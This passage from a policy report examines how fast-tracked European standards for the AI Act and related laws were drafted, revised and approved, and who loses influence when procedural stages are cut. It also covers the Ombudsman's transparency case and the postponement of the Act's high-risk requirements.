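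But the Commission attached restrictions to the citation. All three parts allowed products that let the user go without a password, and the Commission refused to grant those products a presumption of conformity. For toys and childcare products, it also withheld the presumption where the access controls in the second part didn't ensure control by a parent or guardian. For equipment that handles money, it judged that the third part's criteria for secure updates were not enough on their own. A manufacturer affected by one of these restrictions has to pay an independent body to assess its product instead of declaring compliance itself.

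These restrictions don't prove that the committee worked too fast. Whether a user may choose to have no password is partly a policy question, and the committee and the Commission might still have disagreed about it after another year of drafting. Another round of review seems more likely to have improved the secure-update criteria, though that is a guess.

The restrictions did keep the disputed clauses from delaying the rest of the standard. A manufacturer whose product always requires a password could use most of the standard as written, and the clauses that the Commission considered too weak gained no legal effect. The Commission could do the same with an AI Act standard. If it accepted most of a standard on bias but considered one test unreliable, it could cite the standard without giving a presumption of conformity to companies that rely on that test.

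Restricting a flawed clause is better than giving it full legal force, but it leaves companies to deal with part of the unfinished work. They learned of the restrictions six months before the requirements applied. A manufacturer that had designed a product around the published text might have had to change it or find an assessor at short notice.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act extends cybersecurity requirements to most hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from December 2027. The Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for supporting standards in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first one on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the request, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

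That leaves about 13 months before the main obligations apply, which is more time than there was for the AI Act or EN 18031 under their original dates. However, more than 30 standards are in preparation. The first sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity over a product's life, and others are to set detailed requirements for particular products, such as routers, browsers and smart locks.

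The AI Act standards started in the same order, with EN 18286 on company procedures. It's usually easier to agree that a manufacturer must assess risks than to agree on what test a smart lock should pass. The first publication date is therefore a poor guide to when the harder standards will be ready, and it's too early to judge the quality of any of the standards.

### Planning for speed from the start

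In these cases, the time pressure came from a submitter or a law. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, instead tried to design a fast process for data standards, which define the names, units and layouts organisations use to exchange information. For example, a hospital and an insurer need to agree on what each field in an electronic bill means.

*Instant Standard Concept for Data Standards Development* (Folmer, Kulcsar and Roes, 2013) describes an early method for writing standards quickly, which relies mainly on a short timetable to press participants to decide. Folmer, Kulcsar and Roes estimated that the method cut development time by more than half while keeping the quality good enough for organisations to exchange data in practice.

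Folmer and Roes (2016), in *The Pressure Cooker Approach for Open Standards Development*, reported a larger time saving. Across several case studies, development took 25 weeks on average, compared with 36 months for European standards. Users were satisfied with the quality "to a certain extent", and Folmer and Roes thought the approach could still improve.

The reduction from 36 months to 25 weeks, about 84 percent, compares figures that measure different things. The 36 months is an average for European standards on all subjects and includes public enquiries and votes. The pressure cooker mainly covers developing a data standard, often for a single sector whose organisations already want to exchange data. A fair test would compare similar data standards written with and without the method.

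The evaluation also came from people who had developed the method and worked for the organisation behind it. Several case studies are enough to show that a group can write a usable data standard in half a year, but not how often this works or what would happen if participants had strong reasons to disagree. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that a safety standard works, because the users are companies, and the people it should protect may never know it exists.

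In March 2020, under pressure from the pandemic, CEN and CENELEC made existing standards for masks and other protective equipment free so that new manufacturers could start production, which required no drafting. Ordinary cloth masks had no European standard, and in June CEN published a guide to their minimum requirements and testing.

CEN issued the guide as a workshop agreement, which participants in an open workshop approve themselves, without a public enquiry or a vote of the national bodies. Such an agreement doesn't have the status of a European standard, and national bodies don't have to withdraw standards that conflict with it. In 2022 CEN replaced the guide with a technical specification, a more formal document that still ranks below a standard. Manufacturers had guidance within months, and CEN avoided giving a hurried text the authority of a full standard. The speed of publication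 doesn't show how well masks made to the guide worked in practice.

### When did speed do little harm?

A few well-known cases can't show how often quick approval goes wrong, but they suggest what to check before using it, most obviously whether the text already exists and people other than its authors have used it. PDF met both conditions. Office Open XML had also come out of working software, but almost all of that software was Microsoft's, so outsiders had done much less to test whether the text was complete. Most of the AI Act drafts are in a weaker position than either, because their committees are writing new requirements that few companies have tried to follow.

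The number of unresolved comments matters more than the length of the ballot. A committee can safely skip a discussion when few comments remain, but if 1,000 are still open, a short meeting forces it to vote on points it hasn't examined. EN 18286 drew more than 1,000 comments, but its working group had to discuss only the disputed answers, and national bodies then voted on the amended text.

Voters approved changes to Office Open XML without seeing them first. The October 2025 decision for the AI Act standards avoids this problem, but only because known errors stay in the text.

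It also helps to give a hurried document less authority at first. CEN did this with its mask guide, and New Zealand wanted the same for Office Open XML. The Commission similarly withheld the presumption of conformity from parts of EN 18031. An AI Act standard published only as a guide would be of little use to companies, because they need that presumption, but the Commission can still withhold it from clauses that nobody has had time to test.

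## Are quickly approved standards revised more often?

If hurried approval lets errors through, quickly approved standards should need more corrections than others. Nobody seems to have published a study that directly compares how often the two groups are revised. Studies of how long standards last and how many errors people find in them give some indirect evidence.

### Four ways to change a published standard

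A correction fixes an error in the text, such as a wrong formula. An amendment is a separate document that changes or adds requirements and leaves the rest of the edition in force. A revision replaces the whole edition with a new one, and a withdrawal ends the standard, sometimes without a replacement.

Corrections and revisions can come at very different times. ISO published a standard on registering fonts in 1996, corrected it in 2001 and 2002, and replaced it with a technical report in 2020. Somebody counting only revisions would see no change for 24 years, even though the first correction came after five. Since October 2026, ISO and IEC have issued each correction both as a separate document and as a corrected version of the standard, so readers are less likely to miss one.

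Many changes begin with a periodic review. Under CEN's *Review of European Standards*, a review starts five years after publication, or earlier if the committee or the technical board decides to start one, or if a national body or the European Commission requests one. National bodies have 20 weeks to recommend what to do. The committee then decides by simple majority whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. If a European standard is identical to an ISO standard, CEN follows ISO's review instead.

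Some revisions happen only because the rules require them. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, makes a standard inactive if nobody completes a revision within ten years.

### Why do committees revise standards?

Sometimes a committee revises a standard because it made a mistake. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) gives the example of corner fittings, the metal pieces by which cranes lift shipping containers. ISO first approved a design in 1965, after a hard dispute over patents. The committee then realised that it had defined what the fittings looked like but not the loads they had to withstand. It hastily approved a new standard, and owners had to weld new fittings onto thousands of containers at a cost of millions of dollars.

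Other successors appear because the technology has moved on. In 2001, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC34 had just put RELAX, a language for describing the structure of XML documents, through the fast track. RELAX's creators were already working on something newer, so the committee proposed another language that would include the later developments. If we compare only the dates, this case looks much like that of the container fittings.

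A revision can also follow an outside organisation's release schedule. The Shape of Code's *Will programming languages now have to follow ISO fast-track rules?* (2013) reports that updated versions of the JavaScript standard twice went through the fast track to replace the ISO text. A new edition may also add what the first left out, as a later version of OpenDocument did with spreadsheet formulas.

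A standard that goes unrevised for a long time isn't necessarily good, either. If few people use it, few will find its errors, and the committee may confirm it every five years without anyone reading it closely.

### How long do standards last?

Most of the statistics come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For standards, it estimates the "hazard", the chance that a standard still in force will end in the next period. It can include standards still in force, even though nobody yet knows how long they will last.

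Blind (2007), in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, applied the method to PERINORM, a database of formal standards. Faster technological change shortened the standards' lifetimes, which also varied between countries. Blind recommended that standards bodies adapt how they maintain standards to the technology.

*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics* (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, 2011) built on that study and on *Scale of Standards Dynamics* (Heijnen and Egyedi, 2005), which examined change in formal IT standards. It tracked 6,296 information and communications standards, issued between 1990 and 2006, until 2010. These standards went through 18,476 versions, nearly three each. The versions that ended by 2010 lasted 3.5 years on average.

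Standards bodies differed greatly in how long their versions stayed in force. Fewer than half of the versions from JTC 1 lasted more than three years, compared with well over 90 percent of those from the telecommunications arm of the International Telecommunication Union. Comparing fast-tracked JTC 1 standards with ordinary standards from elsewhere could easily make this difference look like an effect of the fast track.

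One of Baron and colleagues' results is closely related to this question. They recorded whether another organisation had already approved a standard before the body in their sample issued it, as when ISO adopts a national standard. Each earlier approval was associated with a 26 to 27 percent higher hazard of the version ending. If 20 percent of versions would otherwise end in a year, about 25 percent would do so after one earlier approval. Each earlier approval was also associated with a 23 to 29 percent higher hazard of a different standard replacing it.

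The measure doesn't separate standards by the procedure they went through, so it isn't clear evidence against the fast track, even though fast-tracked documents also tend to come from another organisation. Another explanation from Baron and colleagues is that each earlier approver is one more organisation that may change the text. The JavaScript standard fits this explanation well.

Breadth mattered more, with the hazard that a version would end rising by 65 to 70 percent for each additional technical category a standard covered. That could matter for AI standards, which often cut across several fields. Baron and colleagues also used the number of new patents in a field to measure how fast its technology was changing, and found that it had no significant effect. This result fits poorly with Blind's earlier finding, and Baron and colleagues concluded that researchers didn't yet understand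 well what drives replacement.

Tamura (2018), in *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards*, studied about 14,000 Japanese national standards, of which about 4,500 had been withdrawn. Their average life was about 30 years. This is much longer than 3.5 years partly because Tamura counted the time until withdrawal, while Baron and colleagues treated every new version as the end of the old one. Tamura also included slow-changing subjects such as steel.

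In Tamura's data, standards related to AI had shorter lives, and standards cited in legislation had longer ones. The AI Act standards deal with AI and also support a law, so the first finding suggests shorter lives for them and the second suggests longer ones. The AI finding is weak evidence about the AI Act standards, because Tamura identified 105 AI-related standards by their titles, and most concerned older applications such as image processing and databases.

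None of these studies measured how quickly a committee had approved each standard. In *Globalisation Forces an Acceleration of Standardization Processes*, Blum and Dannenberg (2008) concluded that standards bodies had become faster. They credited a series of reforms, including agreements in the 1990s to give international standards priority over national ones. Such agreements can save time by avoiding duplicate work, so faster development isn't always a sign of weaker checking.

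### Does more review mean fewer errors?

A standard's lifetime is weak evidence about its mistakes, but the IETF's error reports are better evidence. The IETF never alters a published document, but anyone can report an error in one. RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* separates technical errors from editorial ones, such as spelling or punctuation mistakes, that don't affect the technical content.

*Errare humanum est* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,759 of these reports, filed between 2001 and 2022. About a third of the IETF's standards documents had at least one. Seven percent of all reports came within 30 days of publication, which suggests that a little more reading beforehand would have caught some of the errors. But half of the technical reports came more than three years after publication, so a study that stopped after a year would miss most of them.

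The most useful comparison involved 82 documents that used YANG, a language for describing the settings of network equipment. A team of YANG specialists reviewed 44 of them before publication but not the other 38. Within two years, people reported errors in 25 percent of the reviewed documents and 47 percent of the others. The reviewed documents averaged 0.23 reports of technical errors each, and the others averaged 0.63.

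The sample is small, and the IETF also introduced an automatic checker for YANG in 2016, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports the idea that skipping an expert review leaves more errors in the text.

Across 4,356 documents, McQuistin and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of technical areas represented in the discussion and the number of errors reported later. They counted the areas but did not measure how carefully anyone read the drafts.

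Most people who reported errors had played little part in writing the document. From 2018 to 2022, 72 percent of them had sent fewer than five emails to the responsible working group before publication. Outsiders evidently find mistakes that a working group missed, which is one purpose of a public enquiry, but they need to know the subject and read the text closely.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

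Counting how many fast-tracked and ordinary standards had new editions within five years would not isolate the effect of speed, because the two groups differ in other ways. Standards bodies often fast-track mature documents, and a text that engineers have already used for years, such as the PDF specification, should need fewer repairs. That would make the fast track look safer than it is. But bodies also hurry when a subject is urgent, and urgent subjects tend to change quickly, which would make quick approval look worse than it is.

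Attention also affects how many errors are reported. IETF documents that other IETF documents cite more often have more reported errors, probably because more people read them. A quickly approved standard that supports a law may likewise seem faulty because thousands of companies are checking it line by line.

Baron and colleagues' data on patents could support any of three conclusions, depending on the comparison. They examined whether versions of a standard last longer when nobody can follow it without using patented technology. In a comparison with all other standards in the sample, 294 of these versions ended, about as many as the 301 expected. When the comparison allowed for differences between standards bodies, the expected number was 261, so more ended than expected. In a comparison with a group matched for characteristics such as subject, length and year, 115 ended, fewer than the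 139 expected.

Even if the two groups had the same revision rate, this could hide a serious difference. The numbers below are invented.

| Main reason for a new edition within five years | 100 quickly approved standards | 100 ordinary standards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a mistake | 18 | 5 |
| Follow new technology | 4 | 19 |
| Add something left out | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The quickly approved standards needed more than three times as many repairs, but they needed fewer technical updates because the committee had chosen mature subjects. These differences happened to balance, so quick approval looks harmless when only the totals are compared. Conversely, if quick approval were used mainly for fast-moving subjects, those standards could have twice as many new editions without having any more mistakes.

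### What would a fair test look like?

A better study would match each quickly approved standard with an ordinary one from the same committee and year. The two should also be similar in length, scope, and how much experience people had with the text before approval. Matching on legal status would also help, since companies read a standard more closely when it affects their legal obligations.

The main measure should be the time to the first technical correction, whether it appears in a corrigendum, an amendment or a new edition. The researcher would need to sort changes by cause, because a single new edition can fix a formula, add a test and update a reference to newer technology. Whoever sorts them shouldn't know which procedure the standard went through, and would need firm rules for difficult cases. For example, McQuistin and colleagues mention a document with a missing "not", which looks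 like an editorial slip but reverses a requirement.

Testing whether quickly approved standards are revised more often would require a large sample. Suppose that 25 percent of ordinary standards need a technical correction within three years, and that quick approval raises this to 35 percent. A researcher would need about 330 standards in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If quick approval doubled the rate to 50 percent, about 60 in each group would be enough. JTC 21 is writing only about ten standards for the AI Act, too few to answer the question on their own.

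StanDat, Bjørkholt's database on ISO's standardisation process, might supply some of the data. Researchers would probably still have to read the documents to find the reasons for each change.

The new European procedure, which makes direct publication the default in early 2027, may allow an easier comparison. Researchers could compare drafts that passed their enquiry shortly before the change with drafts that passed shortly after. The date would largely determine which rules applied, so committees would have less opportunity to pick mature texts for the quicker route.

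The comparison should include every draft on both sides of the date, even those that went to a formal vote. Comparing only the drafts that skipped the vote with those that didn't would bring back the original problem, since committees will skip the vote when they think a text needs no changes. Some committees might also rush or delay a draft to choose which rules apply, so a bunching of drafts around the date would be a warning sign.

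### When early revision is the plan

Where the October 2025 decision defers enquiry comments on an AI Act draft to a second edition, an early second edition wouldn't be a sign of failure. If that edition never appears, the standard will look stable in revision statistics but still contain errors that national bodies have already reported.

For these standards, the timing of the corrected text matters most. The delay should be measured from when CEN and CENELEC publish the first edition to when the Commission cites the second edition, which gives it legal effect. If the second edition took as long as EN 18286, the delay would be about two years. If JTC 21 waited for the ordinary five-year review, the 20-week ballot and the revision would bring the total to almost seven and a half years. The Commission can ask for an earlier review, but under CEN's rules the committee still decides whether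 to revise.

The IETF's discouraging record shows how easily postponed corrections can go unmade. McQuistin and colleagues found 930 documents with reported errors that reviewers had set aside for a future update, and only 40 percent of those documents had since been updated or replaced. This isn't a forecast for the AI Act standards, because the reviewers had judged that these errors could wait, some of the documents were recent, and JTC 21 has explicitly committed to starting work.

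Publishing the first edition also changes the incentives. In Farrell and Simcoe's war-of-attrition model, waiting hurts both companies. But once a standard is in force, a company that likes a weak clause loses nothing by holding out, and delay hurts only the side that wants it corrected. The most disputed comments may therefore be harder to resolve in the second edition than in the first.

The committee could therefore finish a second edition on time by leaving those comments out again. To see whether the deferral worked, someone would have to record whether JTC 21 adopted each technical comment from the enquiry, rejected it with a reason or postponed it again.

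## Who loses influence when stages are cut?

The comments a committee postpones probably won't come evenly from all sides. A company with an expert in the working group can argue its case while the group is still writing, so it has less need to comment later. A charity that can't afford those meetings may first see the draft at the public enquiry. Different groups depend on different stages, so who loses influence depends on which stage is cut.

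EU law gives four organisations a special role because they represent groups that large companies can easily outnumber. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC represents trade unions, ECOS represents environmental groups, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of such groups, but it doesn't give them a vote.

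### Who has influence at each stage?

| Stage | Who decides | What the four organisations can do | Shortcut, and who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies | Argue for or against a project | Pause on new projects: anyone with a new subject |
| Drafting | Experts in the working group, by consensus | Send experts | Small drafting group: every expert outside it |
| Committee comments (ISO and IEC) | Chair, after national comments | Comment as liaison organisations | Skipped stage: national committees |
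| Enquiry | National bodies | Comment | Comments deferred to the next edition: everyone who wasn't in the working group |
| Formal vote | National bodies | ANEC, ECOS and ETUC can submit an opinion | Skipped vote: national bodies and these three organisations |

Working group experts have the most direct influence, because they choose what the standard covers and write the first version of every clause. The small drafting group of October 2025 was open only to experts already active in JTC 21. ANEC, which has experts in all the working groups, could in principle have joined, but a charity that had just found the money to take part could not.

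Two weeks earlier, the boards had already postponed every new AI project without a direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. The postponement was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. A trade union that wanted a separate standard on AI at work, for example, would have had to wait.

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the standards bodies to encourage participation at specific stages, including new proposals, technical discussion and comments on drafts, but not at the final ballot. Drafting in a small group is therefore harder to reconcile with the Regulation than skipping the final vote, although a duty to encourage participation is hard to enforce in either case.

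### How much of JTC 21 is industry?

In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no official statistics on this. JTC 21's online list of members shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

The Commission relied instead on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, led by ETUC, launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither industry's share nor the number of experts who replied.

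Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the work as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". *Regulating AI Agents* also reports that members come largely from industry. The survey doesn't rule this out, because people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose 120 of 200 experts work for companies, and 30 percent of them reply, compared with 50 percent of the other 80. The survey would then count 36 company experts and 40 others, so industry would appear to be in the minority despite having 60 percent of the seats.

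The word "independents" is also ambiguous, since it could include consultants whose clients sell AI systems. Counting people also doesn't show who does the writing. An engineer whose employer pays for two days of standards work a week can draft far more than an academic who attends in their spare time.

Public-interest groups are present, however. According to ETUC, the Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 included Equinet, which represents national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights, as well as ANEC, ETUC and SBS. Staff of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended as members of national delegations. SBS chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions.

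The Commission argues that industry has a central role because the work needs its expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve many engineers, but not to hide who employs them.

### Who objected in October 2025?

The most direct opposition came from inside the committee. On 23 October, a week after the boards' decision, the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they considered handing the late drafts to "handpicked experts" a breach of internal rules and of the core principles of standardisation. They stood to lose control of their drafts, but they also knew better than most people which disputes were still open.

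ETUC reported the concerns of "some experts" without taking a side. It added that the chair of JTC 21 had worked with the project leaders and working group heads on an implementation plan that took these concerns into account. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, which describes ETUC's part in the Copenhagen meeting, doesn't mention any objection from ETUC either.

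ANEC's published position concerns the wider reform of Regulation 1025/2012. According to the summary in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC accepts that timely standards are important but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, three months before the October measures. It criticised the ordinary procedure, which it already considered closed and unbalanced.

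The people who objected specifically to the shortcut mostly already had a say in the drafting. That makes sense, because the small drafting group took more influence from them than from groups that had little to begin with.

CEN-CENELEC told the critics that it remained committed to inclusive standards and that each draft would still go through a public enquiry open to everyone.

### Is an open enquiry enough?

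The reply is accurate but incomplete. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. But ETUC warns that some national consultations close before the official European deadline, so a group that relies on that date may comment too late.

A comment at the enquiry also has less influence than an argument during drafting. Suppose a trade union thinks a standard for hiring software should require companies to check a sample of rejected applications by hand. In the working group, its expert could propose the requirement, hear the objections and offer a cheaper version. At the enquiry, the union has to send a finished clause to a national committee, which may decide not to forward it. ANEC says consumers and other public interests still have limited representation on many of these committees.

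People outside the committee also can't see how the experts arrived at the text, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. Outside commenters may repeat an argument the group has already answered, or fail to notice that a harmless-looking phrase is what remains of a disputed requirement. Under the October decision, a comment could affect the first edition only if the draft failed.

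National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry, however, as they did with EN 18286, even though the working group had unanimously agreed on the text. Some may have voted no for tactical reasons, but the result shows that agreement among a working group's experts is a poor guide to what national bodies will accept, and agreement in a smaller drafting group would probably be a worse guide.

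An outside group that wants to stop a draft therefore needs to persuade national bodies, but perhaps only a few. Germany, France and the Netherlands together have over 35 percent of the EEA's population, enough to block a draft under CEN's rules. Lobbying three national committees for a few months may be cheaper than attending a working group for three years. Such lobbying can stop a bad clause, but it is poorly suited to getting a better one written.

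### Do shorter procedures help those with less money?

The long procedure also excludes people. Drawing on its 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the four organisations' main difficulties include the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are run and a lack of skills in standardisation.

The EU covers most of these costs. On average it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects. But these sums have to cover standards on every subject, including AI, toys, machinery and buildings.

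A procedure with fewer meetings should help such organisations, but one that fits the same meetings into less time may harm them. If a standard takes an expert 60 days of work over three years, that is 20 days a year, which somebody with another job might manage. Doing the same work in one year takes more than a day a week. A large company can send a second engineer, but a small organisation may have only one person who knows the subject.

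The AI standards seem to have been sped up mostly in the second way, with strict time limits for resolving comments and more frequent meetings. ETUC's newsletters show at least five European and international AI drafts out for enquiry at the same time in early December 2025, even before most of the requested drafts were ready. Anyone who wanted to comment on all five had to read them in the same few weeks.

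The effect on a consumer group also depends on which stage is cut. Following the drafting takes years of meetings, while submitting an opinion at the formal vote only requires reading the final text closely. Skipping that vote saves the group very little money and removes one of its cheapest chances to object. Shortening the drafting stage would save it much more, provided its expert could still take part.

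Deadlines may weaken these groups in negotiations too. Like the academic authors in Simcoe's study, a trade union often has little to offer except to drop its objections. Under a strict time limit, the other members can simply wait until the union's time runs out.

Nobody seems to have measured participation before and after a standards body shortened its procedure, so it's unclear which of these effects is larger. JTC 21's task group could provide at least a rough answer by repeating its 2025 questionnaire and publishing the response rate.

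In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and to make it easier for smaller firms to take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). OpenForum Europe's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) also lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements. But the proposal would let more standards organisations contribute, which could give small consumer and environmental groups more committees to follow. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

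### When does a standard become law?

Who takes part matters partly because harmonised standards are more than technical advice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone supplied for an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to subject the work to "detailed monitoring".

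In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court also held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people need to be able to read the law. The Commission therefore had to give two non-profit organisations the standards they had requested.

The Commission argues that this applies only after it has cited a standard in the *Official Journal*, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. In its view, the ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that it would have to refuse requests for them, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

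The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the Court hasn't decided this. Its judgment concerned finished standards, and it took no position on minutes or lists of participants. If the Commission is correct, the public has no right to read the text until it's too late to change it.

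After citation, an EU government or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard doesn't meet the legal requirements. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Consumer groups and trade unions can't start this procedure themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

### What did the Ombudsman decide?

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including publishing the experts' affiliations and the minutes, making consultants name their clients, and balancing the membership. The Commission had already answered some of the group's questions in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which cited the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as evidence that transparency is a key principle. But under the same code, participants are not to reveal who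 said something, or whom that person works for, outside the official minutes without consent.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that the expert-group rules wouldn't suit a standards committee. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a strong argument against copying that rule, but publishing each engineer's employer wouldn't exclude anybody. The Commission said only, about publishing employers, that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

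Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

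EU institutions follow 78 percent of such suggestions, according to the annual figures in Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). In this case, though, the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations, which the Ombudsman has no power to investigate. The complaint also predated the October measures, so her finding does not imply approval of the small drafting group or the skipped vote.

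The Commission's review can't fully replace the missing participants either. Its checklist covers, for example, whether a standard is clear and whether its tests are reproducible and suitable for showing compliance. But the Commission says it isn't allowed to interfere with the technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements. It could therefore reject a vague bias test, but might have to accept a clear one even if a trade union would have improved it.

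### Quality or legitimacy?

Leaving people out can make a standard technically worse if they know something the others don't. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how the campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw certain job adverts on Facebook. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France then found the delivery of these adverts discriminatory. People who have investigated such cases are likely to know what a bias test should look for.

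Having more groups in the discussion doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, though. In McQuistin and colleagues' study of the IETF, documents reviewed by specialists had fewer reported errors, but documents discussed by people from more technical areas did not. If quality is the main worry, a standards body could pay an equality expert to review a draft for a few weeks, even in a fast procedure.

Other choices have no technically correct answer. Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants hold a licence that a job requires. Software that identifies every licence correctly will select 50 men and 30 women. To select equal numbers, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. Engineers can measure the errors and the gap, but how large a gap is acceptable is a judgement about fairness. The AI Act's draft standard on bias, which went out for public comment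 in October 2026, has to address such questions.

Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Outside reviewers can supply the expertise but not the legitimacy, because the people affected didn't choose them and can't remove them. ANEC argues that standards should follow political decisions, so the Commission should write clearer requests and keep final responsibility for fundamental rights. If the Commission settled the main questions of fairness before drafting began, the experts would make fewer decisions on behalf of people who aren't taking part, and would probably have less to argue about.

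## What does waiting cost, and how much of it does a skipped vote save?

Late standards do harm too. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

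### Were missing standards the reason?

In the Regulation's preamble, legislators twice blamed late standards for the postponement, but each time they also named other delays. EU countries had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act, and common specifications and other guidance were late. The European Parliament's research service also lists late standards as only one of the reasons. Even with a full set of standards in August 2026, some countries would probably have had nobody ready to enforce the requirements.

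According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements until support for companies, including the standards, was ready, but the final text sets fixed dates instead. Finishing the standards sooner therefore can't bring the requirements into force sooner, as it could have under the proposal, although companies that would rather have no standard also gain less from stalling.

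The postponement was also part of a wider effort to lighten digital regulation. The same Regulation softened the duty to train staff in AI, simplified the registration of some systems and let more small companies use simpler quality management. None of these changes depended on a late standard. Late standards alone also don't easily explain the extra year for products. When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, CEN and CENELEC still hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026, well before the product requirements were due. Late standards probably made the postponement hard to oppose, but legislators had other reasons to want it.

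### Who gained, and who had to wait?

The delay most obviously benefited companies. White & Case advised them to update their compliance plans in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Clancy (2026) reported that banks were relieved in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. National authorities that were running late also gained time.

The people whom the systems assess have to wait for the AI Act's protections. Mondaq lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the postponed uses. A rejected job applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law. But until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the software's supplier to test it for bias or keep the records that might help the applicant prove a case.

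For some products the wait will be much longer. A supplier that puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the requirements apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Suppose a supplier launches CV-sorting software in November 2027 and sells it unchanged for three years. Under the original date, the requirements would have covered the software from launch, but the 16-month postponement exempts it for all three years.

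Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then to avoid significant changes, even useful ones. Most software changes often, so many suppliers may lose the exemption quickly, depending on which changes the authorities count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so this isn't a call for earlier protection. But someone who wants strict rules could also call the changes cosmetic, since moving the date doesn't produce any standards. Legislators asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but the law doesn't guarantee that they will be.

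They also added to the work. The Commission is to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product-safety law. These are to build on the AI Act standards already cited in the *Official Journal*, but only one had been cited by October 2026.

The postponement gave the standards bodies time to reconsider their shortcuts. CEN and CENELEC had agreed to skip the formal vote when the requirements were still due to start in August 2026. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the Commission's proposals weren't expected to affect JTC 21's work significantly. But the new date left a year between the committee's target date for the standards and the start of the requirements, which weakened the case for skipping a vote that takes a few months.

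### How far does AI move while a committee drafts?

The content of a standard also ages during the wait. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares them by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The table shows how much time horizons would grow during different parts of a standard's development if that pace continued.

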